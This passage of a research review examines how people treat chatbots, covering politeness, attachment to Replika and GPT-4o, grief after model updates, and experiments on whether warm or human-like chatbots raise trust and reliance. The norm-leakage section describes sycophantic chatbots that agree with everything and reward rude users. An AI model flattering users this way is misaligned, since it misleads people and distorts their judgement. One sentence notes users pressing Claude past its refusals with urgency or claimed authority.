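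Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 English-language ChatGPT conversations with 10,784 conversations between two people. They counted 32 markers of politeness and related features, adjusted for message length, and compared the two speakers in each conversation. ChatGPT expressed considerably more emotion and warmth than its users (an effect size of 0.47, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum). Users softened their messages slightly more, for example by hedging, apologising and saying please. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that the humans remain socially careful while the AI produces warmth without tact.

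Users and ChatGPT softened their messages about equally. The difference was only 0.04, less than half the 0.09 difference between the two people in the human conversations, so there is little evidence that the users were being careful.

More surprisingly, when one person softened a message to another, the next message tended to match it more closely in vocabulary, style, polite markers and mood, but when ChatGPT did the softening, the match was looser. Some of this may come from how similarity was measured, because one of the four parts compares how often the two messages contain polite markers such as hedges and thanks. If a chatbot hedges and the user answers "shorter", the two messages will automatically score low on that part.

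The human conversations were also chats between equals about topics both had material on, whereas ChatGPT's users mostly ask questions and ChatGPT answers them. Mitiaeva and Xiao therefore compare speakers within each set, not overall politeness between the sets, so their results can't show whether people are more polite to each other than to ChatGPT.

### When people thank or help a chatbot

People doing the same task vary a great deal in how polite they are to an assistant. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) studied 30 people as they followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant. A hidden person played the assistant and answered only when asked. The researchers grouped the users by how often they made different polite and impolite moves. Sixteen were "hyper-efficient" and mostly typed things like "next". Seven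 were polite and engaged, six asked many questions and gave a moderate amount of thanks, and one was extremely polite.

People thanked the assistant for useful information ("Thank you for the info") or while moving on ("Thanks, next step please"). When the assistant apologised for not knowing something, the polite group also comforted it by replying "no worries" or "that's okay". These replies are hard to explain as an attempt to get a better recipe. They look like an ordinary social response, although only about a quarter of the users did this regularly.

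Greetings, thanks and goodbyes without a request made up only 2.3% of the 2023 prompts that Šekrst and Karlić studied and 1.6% of the 2025 prompts. Most of these messages appeared in conversations that were otherwise about a task.

There is less evidence on whether people help AI. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to help a robot that asked politely than one that asked directly. Claude's users often helped it by pasting in text it couldn't open or correcting its mistakes, but this was not much of a favour because they wanted the answer. Some also tried to get past Claude's refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority, which are social tactics but not courtesy.

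### Which reasons for politeness imply trust

Among Americans in Future's survey who said they were polite to AI, 82% said it was nice to say please and thank you, whether to an AI or a human. The other 18% said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. British answers were almost the same. The two reasons add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no other options and the "nice" answer covers several motives.

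One reason people are polite to AI is habit. A person who types "please" in every email will type it to a chatbot without forming any opinion of the chatbot. Another reason is self-image, since people who want to be courteous will be courteous even to a salesman they don't believe. Neither reason implies trust. Respondents who cited fear of an uprising distrust future machines, if they meant it seriously, but we can infer little from that about whether they would believe today's chatbot on tenancy law.

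Some people are polite to AI because they hope for better answers. TechRadar quotes a marketing executive who says polite prompts can improve an AI's performance by up to 30%. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that exaggerated politeness brings no reliable benefit and that the best level of politeness varies with language and culture. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite a 2024 study in which rude prompts made answers worse.

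Elsweiler and colleagues ran 18,000 simulated conversations to test how manners affect the amount of information in an answer. One language model played a cook and another played the assistant. With three small models as the assistant, polite and engaged cooks got between 9% and 18% more facts per recipe step than hyper-efficient ones, though this may be because they asked more questions before moving on. Insulting cooks got about as many facts as polite ones, in longer replies. The researchers did not test whether the extra facts helped the cook. A user who says please to get a better answer believes that the answer's quality depends on how the question is worded, which is a slightly wary belief about how to operate a tool.

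Of the motives for being polite to AI, respect for the machine is the closest to trust, since it usually involves some anthropomorphism. Elsweiler and colleagues mention research in which people were more likely to say they were polite to more advanced AI systems. But people can respect an AI system without relying on it.

"Thank you" may be more informative than "please", because it comes after the answer. Someone who thanks a chatbot and leaves has probably accepted what it told them, as the tenant did. Shao and colleagues had their model label people who use an answer without changing or questioning it, and told it that such users may thank Claude. Their data include how often each pair of labels occurs together, which could show whether polite users accept answers this way more often than blunt users do. Even if they do, a thank-you could mean only that the conversation is over.

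People rely on chatbots without being polite to them. In the Claude records, 66% of conversations had a task with clear stakes, and 56% of those (37% of all conversations) concerned work that would affect outsiders, be hard to undo or have serious consequences. Only 18.5% of all conversations were anything other than blunt, so at least half of the conversations about serious work must have been blunt. Relying on a chatbot for such work doesn't mean accepting its output uncritically, and users reworked the output more often than they used it unchanged. Still, a company that looked for over-trusting users by measuring politeness would miss at least half of the conversations about serious work.

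### What a polite chatbot gains

A chatbot's own politeness is a human-like cue that changes how people see the chatbot. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* (Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks, 2025), 284 university students read a dialogue in which either a chatbot or a human teacher gave a student polite or direct feedback. They rated the polite source higher on benevolence (good will towards the student) and communion (roughly, friendliness), and the direct source higher on agency (assertiveness and getting things done).

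Politeness therefore made the source seem kinder, which could increase trust, but also less forceful, which could reduce it. Someone who wants encouragement may prefer the kind adviser, while someone with a legal deadline may prefer the forceful one. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted chatbots more when they spoke with authority. The students also thought the chatbot less benevolent than the teacher, so its politeness did not make them forget it was a chatbot. However, they were judging feedback to somebody else, and nobody had to act on it.

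Cox and colleagues tested whether politeness makes people less resistant to advice. Psychologists call the irritation people feel when someone seems to threaten their freedom to choose "reactance", and it can make them more determined to do what they had planned. 158 Americans imagined they were about to do something unwise or wasteful, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, and told a chatbot about it. The chatbot replied in one of three styles. The direct one gave an order, "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite one asked whether the person had considered a salad. The third let a blunt opinion slip out and then corrected itself. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

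| Rating | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

People found the polite chatbot the least annoying and the most persuasive, though some found it boring and even its persuasiveness rating was below the middle of the scale. Politeness may not be the only cause. In the examples that Cox and colleagues print, the polite messages often give a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct ones only give orders, so people may have responded to the reasons.

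The chatbot also gave sensible advice every time, so lower resistance was a good thing. When advice is bad, irritation can protect people because it makes them look for objections. If politeness removes the irritation whether or not the advice is sound, it would help people follow good advice but also make them easier to mislead. This experiment can't show whether this happens, since it measured neither trust nor what people did afterward.

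Politeness from a machine can also fail. Cox and colleagues describe research in which people found a polite exercise robot friendly but sometimes insincere, and exercised harder with a rude one. According to another study, a chatbot meant to seem caring can come across as over-apologetic.

### Norm leakage

An industry analyst told TechRadar that disrespect towards AI assistants could spread to dealings between people. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues hypothesise that people practise a terse, commanding style with AI and carry it over into how they speak to and judge other people. They call this norm leakage. Reeves and Nass thought that people applied their social habits to machines, and Gu and colleagues propose that people now also bring some habits from machines into their dealings with each other.

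The suggested mechanism is habit. People who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home, partly because they like to be consistent and partly because they infer what sort of person they are from what they do. Habits are more likely to carry over between similar settings, and a chat with a language model resembles a chat with a colleague much more than a web search does. Gu and colleagues think sycophancy makes the problem worse, because a chatbot that agrees with everything rewards bluntness, and its users may come to find it odd when a capable human objects or asks for a reason.

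In experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people in total, everyone interacted with GPT-4, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI used more demanding language, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The difference in harshness was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person in the AI group was harsher than roughly 59% of the other group. Since the partner was identical, the belief that it was a machine must have caused the difference.

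It is less clear that a habit caused this. Participants also showed less positive emotion when they thought they were dealing with an AI, and a flat mood can make people judge more harshly for a few minutes. Norm leakage, by contrast, predicts a lasting effect that builds up over weeks of practice.

Gu and colleagues' other examples fit the hypothesis less well. In a study of economic games with 4,171 people, those who had met uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans. In another, people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer. Both studies examined reactions to bad treatment by a machine, whereas norm leakage concerns machines that stay helpful when users are rude. Another study found that when AI displays social and emotional abilities, people see other humans as less human and tolerate their mistreatment more. If so, the danger comes from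 how human-like the machine seems, and would exist even for users who are always polite.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the evidence is short-term, that messaging apps had already made people brief, and that some users may practise patience with AI instead. They recommend chatbots that don't flatter, that respond to insults with calm objections, and that make clear they are machines. It is unknown whether that would help, and enforcing courtesy may backfire. Cox and colleagues mention a study in which users became less polite when a voice assistant required them to begin with "Please" instead of "Hey".

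A proper test would randomly assign people to a deferential chatbot or one that requires ordinary civility, have them use it for several months, and compare their messages to colleagues before and after.

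## What people feel towards AI: empathy, attachment and loss

People can thank a chatbot out of habit without feeling anything. But some users feel understood after a conversation, and some become so fond of a chatbot that they grieve when its maker changes it.

### Feeling heard

A comforting reply may work because of its wording or because of who seems to have written it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested the two separately in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. Each participant received a reply from either a person or an AI, with a label that sometimes misstated its source. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally found the AI's replies more supportive, but felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard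 by humans and AI.

The label therefore roughly cancelled out the advantage of the AI's better wording, leaving people feeling as heard by the AI as by a human. Yin, Jia and Wakslak suggest that the AI did well because it concentrated on emotional support and made fewer practical suggestions. Someone upset about moving house, for example, may want sympathy before a recommendation for a removal firm.

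*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or "human + AI". They rated the advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic with the human label than with the AI label. This is a small effect, in which about 61% of people who saw the human label gave a higher rating than the average person who saw the AI label. Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. A doctor who admits to using AI for a first draft may therefore lose as much apparent warmth as one who has AI write the whole reply.

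The penalty makes sense if people care whether there is real feeling behind the words. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people see AI as unable to feel or care, and that these are the qualities that make support effective. Most earlier experiments had assigned people to a human or an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants could choose, and they tended to choose the human even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. High ratings for an AI's replies are therefore poor evidence that people prefer them to a human's.

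Some of the relief may come simply from putting a worry into words. *Third-party evaluators* cites an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally and in other ways whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. A third group that wrote in a diary would test whether a listener is needed.

### Telling a chatbot more

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues tested whether people confide more in a chatbot given a human identity. Twenty-two adults each talked to two identical chatbots, in random order, about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam.

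People wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more. They also found Sam more comforting and more capable of feeling and acting. Yet most suspected that both were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction alone produced a more social response, which is close to what Nass and colleagues argued about computers.

Laban also says that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude", and the experiment was too small to measure them well. With 22 people, a simple comparison of each person's two conversations is statistically significant only if the average difference is at least 0.44 standard deviations. The original politeness experiment has the same weakness. Participants also talked to both partners, so they could guess what the researchers were comparing and respond as they thought the researchers wanted.

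Length is also an imperfect measure of disclosure. Someone who writes three sentences about a divorce has disclosed more than someone who writes ten about a gym routine. People's answers to D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, and people rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Zhou and colleagues' pooled result remains the better guide to the average, and it showed almost no difference between disclosure to humans and to machines.

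### Calling a model a companion

A company can also describe its chatbot as a companion without pretending that it is human. Luka, for example, advertises its chatbot Replika as "The AI companion who cares". In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how such descriptions affect people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos were very similar, but one presented language models as machines, another as tools and the third as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

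| Average rating | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the ratings for thinking and feeling by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had not simply repeated what they heard. A second experiment with 604 people nine months later gave the same result. But viewers of the companion video still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, so the video didn't convince the average viewer that a language model has feelings.

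The companion video did not make people trust the models more either. Its viewers rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for viewers of the tool video. Perhaps people look to a companion for good company more than for reliable output. But the video was about language models in general, and months of conversation with one companion could affect people differently.

### Replika's update in February 2023

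In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 people from Reddit forums who used the AI companion Replika, and asked them about eight kinds of relationship. On average, the users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. They felt about as close to apps and brands as to colleagues and acquaintances, so they were probably more solitary than most people.

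In a second survey, 120 users imagined that various things no longer existed and rated how much they would mourn each one. Replika scored 64 out of 100, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. On a separate scale for disappointment, Replika scored about the same as a favourite app or car. This suggests that users distinguish losing a companion from losing a good product. But the ratings concern an imaginary loss, and Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's channels, which probably attracted its keenest customers.

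Replika users had already experienced a real loss. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". About half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, and many described the change as a rejection. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

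De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotional tone of 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from 23 a day before the Replika update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same months of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the change.

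*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts related to mental health rose fivefold after the update, from 0.13% to 0.65%, which works out to only about 4 posts before it and 63 after. Four times as many posts appeared each day after the update, so some of the increase may come from people who seldom posted until they were upset. To show that the update damaged anyone's mental health, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after.

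### GPT-4o and its successor

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to the older GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option and later set its final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

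De Freitas and colleagues compared the two events using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports the results.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | OpenAI announced the new model in advance |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts expressing loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

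Users of both systems wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger for Replika, as expected for an app for intimate relationships, but the lack of notice may have contributed. It is also uncertain how much the negative share for Replika rose. The daily counts in the 2024 paper imply a rise from about 25% to 38%, half the increase in the later study.

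The last row of the table covers only posts that expressed attachment-related loss, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of Replika's users were in crisis. De Freitas notes that the study picked up people's language and did not assess their health, and that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users. He also says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but he sees a risk that a company's decisions can hurt people once they are attached.

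Only some of the anger over GPT-4o's removal was grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts and found two main reasons for opposing the change. Some people had built the model into their work and saw its removal as a step backwards. Others regarded it as a unique companion and felt grief and betrayal. Lai also found that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the movement, distinguishes supporters who describe a trusted relationship from those who object to how OpenAI treated its customers. Customers can protest fiercely about a product they have no relationship with. When Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with "New Coke", for example, drinkers wanted the old one back.

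Users often described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that the difference was not in empathy. If so, the users may have been reacting to the loss of a familiar character. Similarly, De Freitas and colleagues proposed that Replika users grieve because they think the companion they knew no longer exists, even though the app still works. If this explanation is right, an update that improves a chatbot could upset people as much as one that makes it worse.

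*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companion was changed or lost. It gives two reasons why this grief may be harder. The loss is ambiguous, because something with the companion's name and face still answers. It is also "disenfranchised", meaning that other people don't accept it as a reason to mourn, so the user gets little sympathy. The review can describe these reactions but can't show how many users have them, because half of the studies were purely qualitative and the reviewers selected studies of dependence or grief.

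Reactions also differ between users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed online communities and found that reactions depended partly on how final the ending seemed to users and how much they anthropomorphised the companion.

### What counts as attachment

Psychologists use the word "attachment" more strictly than everyday English, in which anyone who would mourn a chatbot is attached to it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none of the evidence amounted to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They accept that the connections can matter a great deal to people.

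In attachment theory, which began as an account of how infants bond with their carers, an attachment figure serves four functions. Liking someone or seeing them often does not make them an attachment figure. For Replika, there is more evidence about some of these functions than others.

| Function | Meaning | Evidence from Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Wanting to stay close to the figure | Ratings of closeness, which don't show whether users seek it out |
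| Safe haven | Turning to the figure in distress | Users say they can count on it when things go wrong |
| Secure base | Exploring the world more confidently because of the figure | Some users say it encourages them to grow |
| Separation distress | Suffering when apart from the figure | Imagined losses, and posts after the 2023 update |

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported, and the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites Laestadius and colleagues' analysis of 582 Reddit posts, in which users described Replika as both a safe haven and a secure base. The posts can't show whether those users then did anything they would otherwise have avoided, such as applying for a job or going to a party. A stronger study would follow people through stressful weeks, record who or what they turned to first and whether that calmed them, and compare their reactions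 to outages of the chatbot and of another favourite app. However, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* warns that participants who become close to a chatbot during a study may grieve when the study ends and they lose access.

De Freitas takes the opposite view from Impram and Szabo. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, he argues that attachment theory is the right framework for AI companions, and that people also take care of them. The posts that Laestadius and colleagues analysed support the second claim, since many users felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to. This anthropomorphism has a drawback, because a user who feels responsible for a companion may find it harder to leave.

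The disagreement is partly about how much evidence the word "attachment" requires. Impram and Szabo's review includes only work from 2010 to 2025, and they do not claim it is exhaustive. The records of the original database search were lost, so they had to recheck the included studies. The review shows that earlier researchers used the word "attachment" too freely, but not whether some users would meet all four criteria if tested.

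### Addiction and dependence

The case for addiction is weaker. As Dolan explains, relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not a disorder. Use becomes problematic when people lose control over it, let it crowd out the rest of their lives or continue despite harm. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the reactions to Replika's update to withdrawal and suggests a pattern similar to behavioural addiction. But people who lose a husband or a dog are also distressed, and their distress isn't treated as evidence of addiction. Since losing either an addiction or a valued relationship can cause distress, researchers need evidence about control and harm from before the loss.

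*Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Many researchers instead adapt questionnaires about gaming or social media. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of the resulting scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A student who panics because ChatGPT is down the night before a deadline could score highly without feeling any affection for it. The two groups of GPT-4o users that Lai describes might get similar scores for different reasons. Newer questionnaires are designed to separate the two kinds of dependence. According to Research@SMU (2026), psychologists developed an AI Attachment Scale with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, alongside a separate scale for dependency.

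### How common strong feelings are

Most published figures measure personal use of chatbots, which is far more common than strong feelings towards them. In a 2026 poll that Boles cites, 27% of Americans used chatbots for things like relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. *Machine Love* (Cheung, 2026) reports figures from the British government's AI Security Institute showing that one in three people in Britain had used AI for companionship or support, and one in 25 did so daily. The one in three might include someone who once asked ChatGPT how to word an apology to her sister. Daily users are more likely to have strong feelings, but even they may only want advice.

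User figures for companion apps are unreliable. Cheung reports more than 30 million active Replika users in 2026, while De Freitas and colleagues reported 2.5 million two years earlier. The app may have grown, but companies also differ in whether they count everyone who ever signed up or only current users.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI defined attachment and counted the cases itself, and its estimate depends on what people reveal in their messages.

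Asking people directly whether they use AI for companionship may miss some who do, since they may not recognise or admit it. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation records, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some students may have been embarrassed to say so. Others may have chatted in a friendly way while doing homework without feeling any particular bond.

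## Does human-like conversation raise trust and reliance?

People can thank a chatbot or feel understood by it without believing what it tells them. Researchers test whether a human-like manner makes people believe a chatbot more by comparing versions that differ only in manner. The largest such experiment found no effect on trust. Smaller ones suggest that warmth can raise trust ratings a little and may lead people to accept more wrong answers, but that competence and feedback matter more.

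### What makes a chatbot seem human

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, describe two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was an AI, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions, but 68% rated it as at least somewhat human-like, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

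The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third (32%) mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their perspective, 23% how fast it replied and 18% whether it seemed authentic. Only 9% mentioned intelligence and 6% empathy. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth, although many people will call a chatbot conscious if a questionnaire offers the word.

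These percentages are rough. A language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two human coders who sorted a sample agreed with each other only modestly (0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 32% versus 0.5%.

### More human-like, but no more trusted

The second experiment tested whether such features affect trust. The researchers varied the chatbot's design and its sociability separately, which gave four versions.

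| | Less human-like | More human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji, neutral tone, fast and steady replies | Human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and emojis, replies of varying speed and length |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

In the experiment, 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil were each assigned to one version of the chatbot. People rated the version with more human-like design and sociability 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version that was less human-like in both. Making only the design or only the sociability more human-like added about 0.2 points. None of these changes made the chatbot seem more intelligent, competent or conscious.

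Afterwards, each person played a trust game with the chatbot. They started with 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sends 60 keeps 40, and the AI receives 180. The player ends with 130 points if the AI returns half and 40 if it returns nothing. Players gain from sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives, so the amount sent measures trust.

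People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 0.2 standard deviations, and the data ruled out any larger difference in either direction. With about 600 people per version, the plausible range for the difference is about −0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations.

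They also calculated Bayes factors and found that the data were between 12 and 35 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, depending on which two versions they compared. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether describing AI systems in human terms changes what people think of them. It found weak evidence of an effect on one perception of language models, but its other results for language models did not clearly favour either an effect or no effect.

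People wrote more to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one, by 0.25 standard deviations on average. (The paper's text describes this as the number of messages, but its chart shows their length.) The chatbot also wrote more, and each side may have prompted the other to do so. A company could therefore get longer conversations by making its chatbot more human-like, without increasing users' trust.

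Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether people think an AI can help them and shares their goals. Making the AI more human-like changed neither belief in their study. This result fits the view that people trust machines based on how well they perform, and is evidence against the claim that people automatically assume a friendly partner is competent (premise 2 of the argument from reflex to harm).

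However, the game is an odd test of that premise, because the researchers told players that the AI aimed to maximise its own points and that nobody knew how it made decisions. Players therefore had good reason to be wary, however charming the chatbot had been. The result suggests that charm does not overcome an explicit warning that a chatbot is acting in its own interest, which is encouraging if chatbots are like salespeople. It is weaker evidence on whether the tenant would believe a friendly answer about her notice period. Ratings of trust, which included a question on whether the chatbot's information was correct, did not rise significantly either. The experiment gave people no advice to accept or reject, so it measured trust but not reliance or calibration.

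It also covered only short, harmless text conversations. All four versions ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so the differences between them were modest. The researchers wrote an analysis plan but never formally registered it because of an upload error. They say they followed it anyway.

### Brazil and Japan

The overall result could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and more trusting of it. In Japan, the version with a human-like design but little sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users' familiarity with human-like machines may make them quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. The trust findings are based on people's ratings, not on how much money they sent.

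The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one country. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. They also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the least human-like one on six outcomes in six countries. If human-likeness had no effect anywhere, about five of these comparisons would be significant by chance. Because the outcomes are related, these chance results could easily cluster in one country.

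Even the effect on human-likeness was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although the paper's summary describes it as reliable in all the countries. The summary also says, with little qualification, that the effects on trust depend on culture. That may be true, and effects in opposite directions are better evidence for it than an effect in one country and none in another. But to confirm it, researchers would need to predict the Brazilian and Japanese results in advance and replicate them with larger samples.

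### Warmth and competence

An experiment with stronger contrasts did find an effect on trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, each complete 18 interactions with a chatbot about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For half of the participants, the chatbot's warmth and competence varied between minimal, medium and maximal. For the other half, its cognitive empathy (working out what someone is thinking or feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) varied in the same way.

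The table shows how much ratings rose, on a seven-point scale, when each quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy did, though it did not raise trust. Cognitive empathy made the chatbot seem more human and raised trust, perhaps because a chatbot that understands what a person means is also more useful to them.

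These results conflict less with the trust game than they seem to. Raising warmth from minimal to medium produced nearly all of the gain in trust, and raising it further to maximal added almost nothing. An ordinary chatbot may already be warm enough to get most of that gain, in which case making GPT-4o friendlier would add little trust, while making it cold would lose some. The designs also differ. The students tried and rated nine combinations one after another, which makes contrasts obvious, whereas people in the larger experiment saw only one version.

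Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on competence. People still distinguished good chatbots from bad ones when both were warm, but warmth appears to have raised trust in the bad ones too. That could be over-trust, but the experiment can't show whether it was, because it measured only ratings, not whether people accepted wrong answers.

Earlier research also relied largely on ratings. Akbulut and colleagues drew on studies in which fluent speech raised trust in voice assistants, but in an experiment with an AI search engine, people trusted and agreed with the system less when it expressed doubt in the first person. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with eight sliders as they talked. People said the chatbot seemed more human and that they trusted it more, but this may be because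 they liked being in control.

### Following an AI against experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured people's decisions as well as their trust. They gave 407 people in Britain a story about a city planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget to cover them. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

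Every participant's assistant had the same arguments. In some groups it was warm, using emojis and praising the person's questions. In others it explained its points through analogies with the person's job or hobbies. The remaining groups got both features or neither.

In each group, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54% to 60% of those who had approved it at first. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it at first switched to approving it. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably affected these decisions.

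The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only personal references weakened this effect by about 7 points, while the assistant with both features reduced confidence roughly as much as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may reveal an intention to persuade, but that doesn't explain why the combination worked better than either feature alone. For that, they propose that people expect personal references from a warm assistant and find them odd from a neutral one.

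The researchers also asked people how much they trusted the assistant's competence and how comfortable and secure they felt with it (emotional trust). Only trust in its competence predicted whether people rejected the budget. People with more emotional trust tended to lose less confidence in the experts. But the two kinds of trust were closely related, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. People also rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just taken its side.

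The experiment measured reliance, but it can't show over-reliance because the story had no correct answer. It may also exaggerate how readily people prefer an AI to experts, because participants heard the assistant's objections last and the experts couldn't reply. A comparison group given the same objections from a human critic, or with no author named, might have switched just as often.

### Warmth and wrong answers

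The same three researchers tested over-reliance directly in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They asked 199 people six factual questions with four options each, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered all six questions and got three wrong. Half of the participants saw plain answers. The others saw the same content with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and a cheerful offer to explore the subject further. Everyone could search the web or consult another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

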